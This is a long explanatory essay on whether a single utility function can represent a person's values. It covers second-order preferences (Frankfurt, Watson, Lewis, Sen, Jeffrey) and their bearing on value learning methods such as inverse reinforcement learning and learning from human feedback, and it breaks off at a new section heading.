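# Second-order preferences, commitment to groups, and whether one utility function can represent what a person values

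## What a single utility function is supposed to represent

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that, of any two, the one a person prefers gets the higher number. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and artificial intelligence researchers use them when they try to have machines learn what people value by watching what people do. Much of this work relies on the seldom-stated assumption that one utility function represents everything a given person values, which is the single-utility-function assumption. Two ordinary facts put it in doubt. People have preferences about their own preferences, and they act on commitments to groups and rules even when doing so leaves them worse off.

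A woman who smokes lights a cigarette whenever she has one and a free moment, but she wishes she did not want cigarettes. A factory worker's union calls a strike for higher pay. The strike has enough support to succeed without him, and everyone will get the pay rise, so he could stay at work, keep his wages and still get the rise, but he joins the strike.

A single utility function could give smoking a higher number than not smoking, which fits what the smoker does, or a lower number, which fits what she wishes were true of her. It could rank striking above working, which fits what the worker does, or working above striking, which fits his financial interest. Either way, the numbers leave out something true of the person. Whether different numbers or more finely described options would capture what is missing depends on what the numbers are for.

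### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent a preference relation, which is a person's ranking of options in pairs. In each pair she ranks, she either prefers one option or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the two conditions that theorists usually place on this relation. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, the person regards A as at least as good as B, or B as at least as good as A, or both, in which case she is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she regards B as at least as good as A, and C as at least as good as B, then she regards C as at least as good as A.

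The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and currently owns A. She will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She now owns A again but has less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* makes explicit that the argument also requires her to be willing to pay some further sum for the next swap, however much she has already lost.

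When the set of options is finite, a utility function can assign numbers that match a person's ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. But as an earlier edition of *Preferences* notes, Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking over an infinite set can lack a utility function. His counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, in which a second good counts only between options that tie on the first.

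Suppose a person ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations. A utility function that assigns 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff matches her ranking, and so does one that assigns 1, 2 and 100. Theorists call such a function ordinal because its numbers represent only the order of her preferences. But the two functions give different results for a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The toss averages 2 on the first, the same as Bangkok, and 50.5 on the second, far above Bangkok. Her ranking of the three holidays is not enough to determine which is right.

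John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by including gambles in the ranking. Suppose she finds Bangkok for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a three in four chance of Cardiff and a one in four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok is at 4. The zero and the unit are still free choices, but her preferences over gambles fix the relative size of the gaps, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale.

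Their theorem identifies when this procedure works for every gamble. Her preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must meet two more conditions:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then she also finds "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.

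All four conditions hold if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks every lottery L by its expected utility. A lottery's expected utility, EU(L) = Σ pₖu(Oₖ), is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Actual people often break Independence, and seem sensible while doing it. The French economist Maurice Allais made the case in the 1950s with pairs of lotteries like these. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Write out the expected utilities and cancel what the two sides share. The first preference requires 0.34u(2400) to be greater than 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No function u can do both. (One can redescribe "nothing" as "nothing,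 when I could have had $2,400 for sure", which removes the contradiction at the price of changing what the options are.)

Incomplete preferences are a separate reason for doubt. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and this need not be indifference. *Preferences* distinguishes gaps that knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that cannot close because the person has no common basis for comparing the advantages and drawbacks involved. A utility function ranks every pair of options, so any single function will include rankings she has never made. An alternative is to use all the functions that respect the preferences she does have. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly general conditions, these functions are enough to recover her incomplete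 ranking, but this means using many functions to represent one person. The smoker and the worker have a different problem, since both may have a definite view of every option in front of them.

Defining preference as choice eliminates incompleteness, because a person faced with two options takes one of them, and so every pair is ranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists reject this definition and regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. The disagreement matters beyond completeness because it concerns whether a utility function represents a person's choices or the judgements that explain them.

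### Four readings of the assumption

"Utility" once meant pleasure. Economists of the nineteenth century largely agreed that people seek pleasure and that amounts of it explain their decisions, so a preference for X over Y simply followed from X's yielding more. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts, and made do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states at all. Most economists did not follow him the whole way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but the word "utility" survived each change of meaning. Someone who speaks today of a person's utility function may have any of four claims in mind:

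- it summarises her choices, so that a higher number goes to whatever she picks;
- it describes her motives, so that the numbers correspond to what moves her to act;
- it measures her welfare, so that a higher number means she is better off;
- it is what an AI system acting for her should maximise.

The claim about choices is by far the weakest, and it can be true while the other three are false. A utility function that assigns 1 to the worker's striking and 0 to his working a normal day correctly summarises what he chose. The same function would fit a man who enjoys picket lines, one who dreads his workmates' contempt, or one who thinks it wrong to accept a pay rise that others went on strike to win. These motives would lead to different acts if the circumstances changed, for example if the picket moved indoors or if nobody could find out who had worked, but the function does not distinguish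 between them.

According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and they need not even have the concept. So a theorist who has shown that a utility function fits someone's choices still needs a separate argument to show that it describes what goes on in that person's head.

In the same example, the worker loses wages and gains nothing that he would not have had anyway. Unless staying at work would have tormented him, the option he chose, which has the higher utility number, leaves him worse off. *Preferences*, following the economist Amartya Sen, concludes more generally that preferences can be read as judgements about welfare or as the basis of choice, but not as both at once, since people also choose out of habit, tradition and moral principle. Even a complete von Neumann–Morgenstern function would not determine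 how well off anyone is. Two people can share every preference, including those over lotteries, while one's options range from torment to a dream come true and the other's from bad to quite bad.

The smoker's case shows what is wrong with moving straight from choice to the fourth claim. A household machine that maximised the best summary of her choices would keep the cupboard stocked with cigarettes. It would be right about what she picks when cigarettes are there, but it would be working against a wish she would state to anyone who asked. People disagree about whether the machine should respect that wish or defer to what she actually does, and a better record of her choices would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what a machine ought to do for her.

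### How machines use the assumption

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value instead of being programmed with it. The oldest of the current methods is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns the behaviour that collects the largest total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from the behaviour. A researcher records what a person does in various situations, assumes that the person was acting, at least roughly, to maximise a sum of rewards over time, and has an algorithm search for a reward function that makes sense of the recorded behaviour. A machine can then maximise that function on the person's behalf.

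The assumption enters at the second step, and the search cannot test it, because every candidate the algorithm considers is a reward function. If the person was acting on two motives that no single function combines, the algorithm will still return whichever function fits least badly.

Learning from human ratings, the usual way of turning a language model into an assistant, works the same way but uses different evidence. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the typical procedure in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. A model produces two responses to a prompt, and a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better one. Developers train a reward function on many such picks so that it scores chosen responses higher than rejected ones, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the language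 model on the same kind of paired choices without a separate reward function. The ratings usually come from many people, so the resulting function need not be any one person's utility function.

People are inconsistent, of course, and a method that expected perfect maximisers would break down at the first odd choice. The standard remedy is a noisy-choice rule, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality after a formula in statistical mechanics:

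P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, U(c) is its utility to her (its expected utility, where the outcome is uncertain), and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit of utility. At β = 0 she picks it half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks it approaches 100%. The odds between two options depend only on β and the gap between their utilities, so the other available options don't affect them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the rule as part of a wider case against preference-based alignment, and lists the justifications that its users give. One treats it as the probability distribution that assumes the least while remaining consistent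 with certain facts about observed behaviour. Another derives it from a model of an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best.

To learn utilities from behaviour, an observer applies the rule in reverse. Suppose the smoker lights up on nine of every ten occasions when she could. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the utility advantage of smoking over abstaining must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Her choices determine only this product, not β or the utility advantage separately. On the tenth occasion, she may have abstained because her wish to be rid of the habit won. With one utility for smoking and one for abstaining, the rule treats that occasion as noise, just as it would if she had mislaid her lighter. An observer who believed that her wish was better evidence of what she values than her habit would instead treat the abstention as signal and the smoking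 as noise. The formula gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

A system that had watched the worker choose higher pay over lower pay for years could mistake the strike for a slip, or wrongly conclude that he likes striking. Its designers could prevent both mistakes by giving it a richer description of the options, with features such as "takes a benefit that others paid for", but they would then be supplying part of the answer that the system was meant to find.

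The best-known statement of the aims behind this research is due to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. People almost never manage to write down an objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong one will resist interference. He proposes three principles instead:

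1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle is a version of the fourth claim above, about what a machine should maximise. The third is more careful than Samuelson's proposal, because here behaviour is only evidence of preferences and does not define them. Russell's formal version is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one payoff function. In the basic version, only the human knows the function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff functions, revises it as it watches the human act, and tries throughout to maximise the true one. A robot that is uncertain what its human wants never has a positive reason to stop her from switching it off, because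 her reaching for the switch gives it information about what she wants.

The robot is unsure which payoff function is the human's, but it is certain that she has one. Its probability distribution covers only payoff functions, so it leaves out the possibility that no single function captures what she values. Russell mentions extensions to humans who do not know their own preferences or who choose imperfectly, and he lists as open problems what a machine should do about malicious preferences and about preferences that change over time. These concessions do not cover the smoker, who knows what she wants and wishes that she wanted something else.

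### How common the assumption is

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) likewise finds that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values. Neither source quantifies how common these assumptions are, but Smart and colleagues did so in a review dated August 2026.

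The reviewers began with four heavily cited papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 after discarding those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two reviewers read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, as part of the technical method. Only 9% base values on principles.

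The 87% figure should be read with caution. Pairs of reviewers agreed on that question 84.2% of the time, but when nearly every paper gets the same answer, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.365, and it was 0.221 for the question of whether a paper defines values. All four starting papers also concern learning from human feedback or the training of assistants, and Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is built into that method, so a high figure was close to guaranteed. And a team can fit a reward function because it makes a chatbot more useful, without believing that the function captures everything its raters value. The review is good evidence that alignment researchers who train models on human feedback routinely work with a single function to be maximised, but much weaker evidence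 of how many would defend the single-utility-function assumption.

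## What it means to have a preference about one's own preferences

Suppose a woman smokes whenever she can but wishes she did not want to. Her preference for a cigarette over no cigarette is a first-order preference, since it compares ordinary options. Her wish not to want cigarettes is a second-order preference, which some writers call a meta-preference, because it compares first-order preferences she might have. A record of her choices leaves this wish out. How much that matters depends on what sort of thing the wish is, and on whether there is better reason to count the wish than the craving as what she values.

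Much of the discussion goes back to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than choice theory, so he discussed desires, not preferences. A preference compares two objects while a desire has only one, but the structure carries over easily. Someone who wants to want exercise more than television would prefer to prefer exercise.

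### Wanting a desire and wanting it to win

We learn very little about a person from the fact that they want to do something. They may want something else more, may never act on the want, and may not even know they have it. Frankfurt therefore defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act, or would do so if the occasion came.

"He wants to want it" can mean that he wants the desire to move him to act, or only that he wants to feel it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would treat them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to crave the drug but does not want to take it, and before the craving starts he may sensibly make it impossible for himself to get any. Wanting to crave the drug does not imply that he already craves it, and taking it might satisfy none of his current desires.

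Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. For example, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. He must already have that desire, but having it is not enough to satisfy the volition. If he spends the morning reading the news, the volition is unsatisfied, even if he wanted to work the whole time.

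The smoker could have either kind of wish. If she wants the craving gone, a medicine that removed it would satisfy her. If she only wants her desire to abstain to win, she could crave cigarettes for the rest of her life and be content, so long as she held out. Emptying her cupboard would stop her smoking in both cases, but strictly speaking it would satisfy neither wish. She would still have the craving, and the lack of cigarettes, not her desire to abstain, would keep her from smoking.

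### Three addicts who all take the drug

Frankfurt compares three men with the same physiological addiction, all of whom take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks this makes sense of the odd things such a man may say, for instance that the force driving him to take the drug is not his own. The craving is his in one sense, but he has sided with his desire to refrain and so, as Frankfurt puts it, identifies with that desire.

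Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but no second-order volitions, and he thinks that all very young children and all non-human animals with desires are wantons. A wanton addict can plan carefully how to get the drug, and he can feel torn between taking it and refraining, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would do what he could to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that the addict's will is free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt thinks the addict still takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to move him, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

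The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton all take the drug, so a utility function that ranks taking it above refraining fits that choice for all three. Their other behavior would probably differ, since the unwilling addict tries every cure he can think of and the willing addict would refuse one. To learn what these men value, one could follow Frankfurt and ask which desires they want to be moved by. The unwilling addict would name the desire to refrain, the willing addict would name the desire for the drug, and the wanton would have no answer.

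This question can bring out only so much. Frankfurt puts no restriction on a person's grounds for a second-order volition, so she may form one on a whim. People also don't have second-order volitions about everything. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, gives the example of his own annoyance at people who constantly grin. He does not much care whether he goes on being annoyed, and he would readily consider losing the distaste if someone gave him a method and a motive. Most people's preferences between brands of tea are presumably like this. A search for second-order volitions would probably turn up a short list, not a ranking of everything a person might choose.

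### Neighbouring attitudes

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences, and it is easily confused with a long-term preference. Suppose a man wants a motorbike now but wants a comfortable retirement more, so he leaves his savings alone. Neither want is about his own preferences. He doesn't mind wanting the motorbike, and he might be sorry to lose his interest in motorbikes. Second-order preferences also don't always favour the distant future. A woman who saves every spare pound may wish she had more appetite for spending while she is young.

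A person can hold a moral belief without a matching second-order preference. For example, a man may think it wrong to eat meat, eat it anyway, and refuse a free pill that would remove his taste for it. He believes that he acts badly, but he prefers to keep the preference that leads him to do so. Second-order preferences can also arise without a moral belief, as when someone wishes she enjoyed opera because all her friends do, but doesn't consider this a moral matter.

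A second-order preference differs from a mistaken belief about oneself, though in both cases what a person says fails to match what she does. Suppose a man tells everyone that he prefers quiet holidays, but he is always bored by the third day at the lake and always happy in crowded cities. If he reads his old holiday diaries, he should admit that he was wrong about himself. But a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes already accepts that she wants them, so more evidence that she does is no evidence against her wish.

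People can also have preferences about other people's preferences. If a father wants his daughter to like mathematics, only a change in her could satisfy him. He can rank worlds in which she likes mathematics above worlds in which she doesn't, just as he ranks worlds in which she is healthy above worlds in which she is sick, and this creates no conflict within him.

### Sen's ranking of rankings

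A person with a second-order volition favours one of their desires over another. The economist Amartya Sen went further and proposed ranking a person's possible preference orderings as wholes, first in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) and again in *Rational Fools* (1977). He did so because he objected that economists expect one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and choices, an objection that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

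Let X be the set of options, and let Y be the set of all orderings of X, where an ordering is a complete and transitive ranking. A meta-ranking is a ranking of the members of Y. For two orderings R and R′, the statement R ≽* R′ means that R is at least as good as R′ by some standard, such as how moral it would be to act on each one. The meta-ranking must be transitive but may be incomplete, so the person may leave some pairs of orderings unranked.

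The worker whose union has called a strike can serve as an example if he has a third option, which is to stay at work and pay part of his wages into the strike fund. Suppose that he strikes. Suppose also that in an earlier dispute, when his contract barred him from striking, he kept all his wages. Three of his orderings might then look like this:

| Ordering | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
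| W, by his own welfare | work and keep the wages | work and give | strike |
| C, by his actual choices | strike | work and keep the wages | work and give |
| M, by his moral judgement | strike | work and give | work and keep the wages |

Three options can be ordered in thirteen ways, counting ties, and a meta-ranking can cover any or all of these orderings. If he ranks M, C and W by how moral they are, they come in that order. C differs from M only over what to do when he cannot strike, while W reverses M completely.

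Another ordering, D, puts giving first, striking second and keeping the wages last. C and D each differ from M on a single pair, but not the same pair. He may have no view about whether it is morally better to be a person who acts on C or one who acts on D. That need not mean he judges them equally good, even though each differs from M only once.

A meta-ranking lets us describe the worker without deciding which of W, C and M is "his" preference ordering. He has all three, and a view about how they compare. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) builds on this criticism of the assumption that people consistently maximise utility, aiming to find a non-utilitarian standard for assessing welfare and deprivation.

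But someone looking for the worker's values still has to ask what standard the meta-ranking uses. If he ranked the same orderings by how comfortable a life each would give him, W might well come first. Even a moral meta-ranking is not automatically a second-order preference. The meat-eater who would refuse the pill puts a vegetarian's ordering at the top of his moral meta-ranking, but he does not want to have it. (Richard Jeffrey gave preferences among preferences a formal treatment of their own in 1974. Whether they override first-order preferences is a further question.)

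### What gives the higher desire its authority

Frankfurt's account seems to imply that the unwilling addict values whatever his second-order volition favours. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why this should be so, since the volition is itself only another desire. To add it to the conflict between the craving and the desire to abstain is, in his words, "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict might not care whether his second-order volition wins, in which case he would be a wanton one level up. If he does care, and this gives the volition its authority, then that authority comes from a third-order desire, about which the same question arises, and so on without end.

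Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving her no further question to ask. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go any higher. And if decisive commitment is what matters, the levels of desire are irrelevant, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. The smoker can resolve not to smoke without forming any attitude towards her desires.

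A philosophy blog post, *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), raises a related puzzle about why the addict wants to lose his craving for heroin. This second-order desire presumably rests on another desire, and the obvious candidate is his desire to be healthy, since losing the craving would help. But he wants heroin more than he wants health, so by the same reasoning he should want even more strongly to lose his concern for health, which interferes with his heroin use. Suppose the craving has a strength of 10 and the concern for health a strength of 6. If second-order desires merely inherit these weights, he should want to keep the craving, which would make him a willing addict.

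One possible explanation is that the addict's craving reaches 10 only when it strikes, and he forms his second-order desire between cravings, when his health matters more to him. His wish to be rid of the craving would then reflect what he wants when he is calmer, which may or may not be a reason to give that wish priority. Another possibility is that he bases the wish on his belief that heroin is ruining his life, rather than on the strength of his desires. This is close to Watson's own view.

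Frankfurt returned to the regress in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). He compares the person to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, a person can stop asking which desire to side with if she commits herself without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. She is wholehearted when she is no longer divided about where she stands. Frankfurt later added that this does not require a further desire or decision. It is enough that, after reflecting, she feels no urge to change her state of mind.

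Wholeheartedness does seem to stop the regress, since a person can be free of inner conflict without having any higher-order attitude. It does less to explain why the desires a person is wholehearted about have authority. Checking a sum is worthwhile because the sum has a right answer, but it is not obvious what an inquiry into one's own desires would have to get right. If it has to get right which desire is worth acting on, Frankfurt's position becomes something like Watson's. If wholeheartedness requires only the absence of conflict, then a complacent person qualifies, and so does someone whom a cult has trained never to doubt. Anyone using wholeheartedness to find out what people value would have to look at how they came to be free of conflict, as well as whether they are.

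### Valuing as judging something good

Watson instead distinguishes desires by where they come from. Some come from a person's judgement that a thing is good or worth doing, while others, such as hunger, anger and cravings, arise and persist whatever she judges. In his terms, her valuational system consists of the considerations that produce her all-things-considered judgements about what to do, and her motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her to act. The two mostly overlap, since nobody would believe that a person valued something if it never moved her. When they differ, she does one thing while thinking another better.

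One of Watson's examples bears directly on utility functions. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, but she doesn't act on it. A utility function could represent this by giving the drowning some positive value, which her love for the child and her fear of the consequences heavily outweigh. Watson thinks this is false of her, because she does not value drowning the child even slightly. He also contrasts two men who both abstain from sex but value it differently. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, though he regards giving up sex as a real loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining.

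On this account, second-order volitions follow from judgments about what is better to do. The smoker first judges that it would be better not to smoke, and her reasons for that judgment also give her reason to want her desire to abstain to prevail. Her wish about her cravings would then be good evidence of what she values, but it would not be what makes it her value. Watson adds that people often come to value courses of action they had never desired before, so a survey of their existing desires would miss some of what they value.

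The natural way to find out what a person values is to ask her what she thinks worth doing and why. Watson identifies values with the principles and ends that a person would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". His examples show why the moment matters. A strong desire can temporarily change what someone is disposed to call good, so that she regrets the judgement once the desire has passed. Upbringing can also leave desires that can be mistaken for values. A man taught that divorce is always wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of one long after he has ceased to see any justification for staying married.

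Discarding every bodily desire would also be a mistake. People value dinner partly because they get hungry, and many would feel a loss if tasteless capsules eliminated both hunger and meals. Watson also admits that the picture of a person with a fully worked-out conception of the good is "something of a fiction". A person may be unable to resolve some conflicts among her values, and the questioner would have to leave them unresolved.

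Watson's account has trouble with people who commit fully to something they do not judge to be best. A lawyer might give up her practice to draw comics, believe for the rest of her life that the law was the more worthwhile career, and have no regrets. It would be strange to say that she values drawing comics less than the law. Frankfurt's idea of wholeheartedness describes her better than Watson's idea of all-things-considered judgement.

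### Valuing as desiring to desire

Watson explains valuing in terms of judging something good, which leaves open what it is for something to be good. The philosopher David Lewis wanted a definition that mentioned only psychological facts. His 1989 paper came from the same symposium as Smith's and had the same title. According to the reprint of *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis then defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict who craves a high but wishes he did not crave it does not value the high. If he wishes he wanted to be sober, he values sobriety, even if it does not appeal to him now.

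For Lewis, the ideal conditions are those in which a person imagines as fully and vividly as possible what having the thing would be like. What the smoker now wants to want shows what she values. Whether she is right to value it depends on whether she would still want to want it after imagining life without cigarettes in this way.

Lewis's formula counts too much as valuing. Frankfurt's doctor wants to want the drug, but he does not value taking it. A defender of Lewis could require that the person want the desire for its own sake, which rules out the doctor but may also rule out the smoker. If she wants to want to abstain only to protect her lungs, her second-order desire is a means to health. Under the restriction, it does not show that she values abstaining, though she might still value health. A questioner would then need to know her reasons for the second-order desire as well as its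 object.

Smith argues that a higher-order attitude does not make a concern less arbitrary. He would consider giving up his dislike of constant grinning, but not his concern for justice. One possible explanation is that he dislikes the person he would be if he did not care about justice. Smith replies that a version of him who cared only for himself would dislike the actual Smith for caring about anything else. He thinks it more plausible that he has the higher-order attitude because he already believes that his concern for justice has a justification. Smith is writing about moral concern and is not addressing Lewis's definition of valuing. But if his argument holds for values in general, it supports Watson's claim that the judgement comes first and the second-order desire follows from it.

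The accounts disagree about fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a woman visits her difficult father every Sunday because she thinks it worth doing. She does not enjoy the visits and has never wished that she wanted to make them. On Watson's account, she values the visits because she judges them worthwhile and acts on that judgement. On Lewis's, she does not, because she has no desire to desire them. On Frankfurt's, the answer depends on whether she wants her sense of duty to be what moves her to visit, and she may never have thought about it.

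## Whether one utility function can hold both orders of preference

A woman prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would rather prefer abstaining. Her first preference compares two acts, while her second-order preference compares two conditions she could be in, wanting to smoke and wanting to abstain. A ranking that covers conditions as well as acts might therefore include both preferences. If both were recorded as rankings of the two acts, smoking would be above abstaining and abstaining above smoking. By transitivity, smoking would then be better than itself, and no utility function can represent such a ranking.

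Three years after Frankfurt's paper on free will, the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a ranking of this kind in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). He modelled the unwilling addict as someone who has preferences she does not prefer to have.

### Ranking propositions

In Jeffrey's theory, utilities belong to possible worlds, where a world is a complete way that things might turn out. A proposition is true in some worlds and false in others. To find how desirable a proposition A is to someone, take the worlds in which A is true and average their utilities, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is if A is true:

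des A = E(u | A)

A person prefers A to B when des A is greater than des B. Jeffrey observes in a later chapter, *Decision*, that this lets people rank things they have no power over. Someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing she can't affect the weather.

"I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, and it also has a desirability. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the connective Jeffrey introduced for this, "Pref", which joins two sentences to make a third, as "implies" does. Pref(A, B) means "I prefer A to B". Because Pref(A, B) is itself a sentence, it can go inside another Pref, so the same notation can express second-, third- and fourth-order preferences. The smoker's first-order preference is Pref(smoke, abstain), and her second-order preference is Pref(Pref(abstain, smoke), Pref(smoke,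 abstain)).

The worlds have to be detailed enough to include whatever the person cares about. Jeffrey's example is someone who would rather gain $1,000 by work than by theft. Her preference makes no sense if the outcomes are described only by the money, so he splits "gains $1,000" into gaining it by work and gaining it by theft. For the smoker, the split is between smoking when she wants to and smoking when she doesn't. This redescription is fairly harmless, because the smoker would bring up the difference herself.

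### The smoker in numbers

Suppose she is thinking about tomorrow evening. She might smoke or abstain, and she might want to do either, where "wants to smoke" is short for "prefers smoking to abstaining". Suppose also that she assigns these utilities and probabilities:

| Tomorrow evening | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes and wants to smoke | 4 | 0.72 |
| She abstains but wants to smoke | 1 | 0.18 |
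| She smokes but wants to abstain | 2 | 0.01 |
| She abstains and wants to abstain | 6 | 0.09 |

The best evening is one when she neither smokes nor wants to. Smoking to satisfy a craving is pleasant enough, and sitting through a craving is miserable. Jeffrey's formula gives the desirability of each act:

- smoking: (0.72 × 4 + 0.01 × 2) / 0.73 ≈ 3.97
- abstaining: (0.18 × 1 + 0.09 × 6) / 0.27 ≈ 2.67

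It also gives the desirability of each want:

- wanting to smoke: (0.72 × 4 + 0.18 × 1) / 0.90 = 3.4
- wanting to abstain: (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 6) / 0.10 = 5.6

So she prefers smoking to abstaining, and she prefers wanting to abstain to wanting to smoke. One utility function produces both rankings. They are consistent because the first groups the four cases by what she does and the second groups them by what she wants.

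Jeffrey uses tables like this to test rules of inference. He shows that preferring A to B doesn't imply preferring B's being false to A's being false. His counterexample is a man who prefers death to dishonour and means to kill himself if he is dishonoured. With the probabilities and utilities Jeffrey picks, being dead tomorrow has a desirability of 0.5 and being dishonoured today has −2.9. But staying alive has 6.8 and keeping his honour only 5.5, because staying alive is a sign that his honour is intact. The smoker's table shows that preferring A to B doesn't imply preferring to prefer A to B either.

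For Jeffrey, a set of preferences is consistent if at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities makes them all true. The smoker's preferences are consistent by that standard.

She leaves a 10% chance that she will want to abstain tomorrow. If she were certain that she would want to smoke, the average for wanting to abstain would be zero divided by zero. Jeffrey runs into the same difficulty elsewhere in *Decision* and takes the conditional probabilities as given instead of calculating them as ratios. She can do the same. If her probability of abstaining, given that she wants to, is 0.9, then wanting to abstain is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, however unlikely she is to want to.

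### Holding the want fixed

Part of abstaining's score of 2.67 comes from its being good news about what she wants, which is odd because abstaining tomorrow evening may do nothing to produce the want. The chance that she wanted to abstain is about 1% if she smokes and 33% if she abstains.

Many decision theorists think this is a flaw in the whole approach. Joyce (2022), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, reports that "causal" decision theorists object that Jeffrey's account fails to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates. Jeffrey illustrates the problem with a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s. Suppose smoking is harmless, but one version of a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. People with the bad version have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For people with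 the good version, the figures are 50% and 1%. A smoker who gives herself a 30% chance of having the bad version should put her chance of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting then has the higher expected utility, by 1.8. But if she learned which version she had, continuing would have the higher expected utility, by 4.2 or 4.96 depending on the version. Quitting had the advantage at first only because it would be evidence that she had the good version.

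The same check gives a different result for the woman in the table. Smoking is still better, by 4 to 1, if it is fixed that she wants to smoke, but abstaining is better, by 6 to 2, if it is fixed that she wants to abstain. When she doesn't know which she will want, she can use the causal version of the theory that Jeffrey prefers, which is due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It weights each case by the probability of the want regardless of what she does. Smoking is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, and abstaining 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Abstaining would be worth more only if she put her chance of wanting to smoke below four in seven. So neither her preference for smoking nor her preference about what to want depends on treating acts as news.

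### Whether a rational person can prefer other preferences

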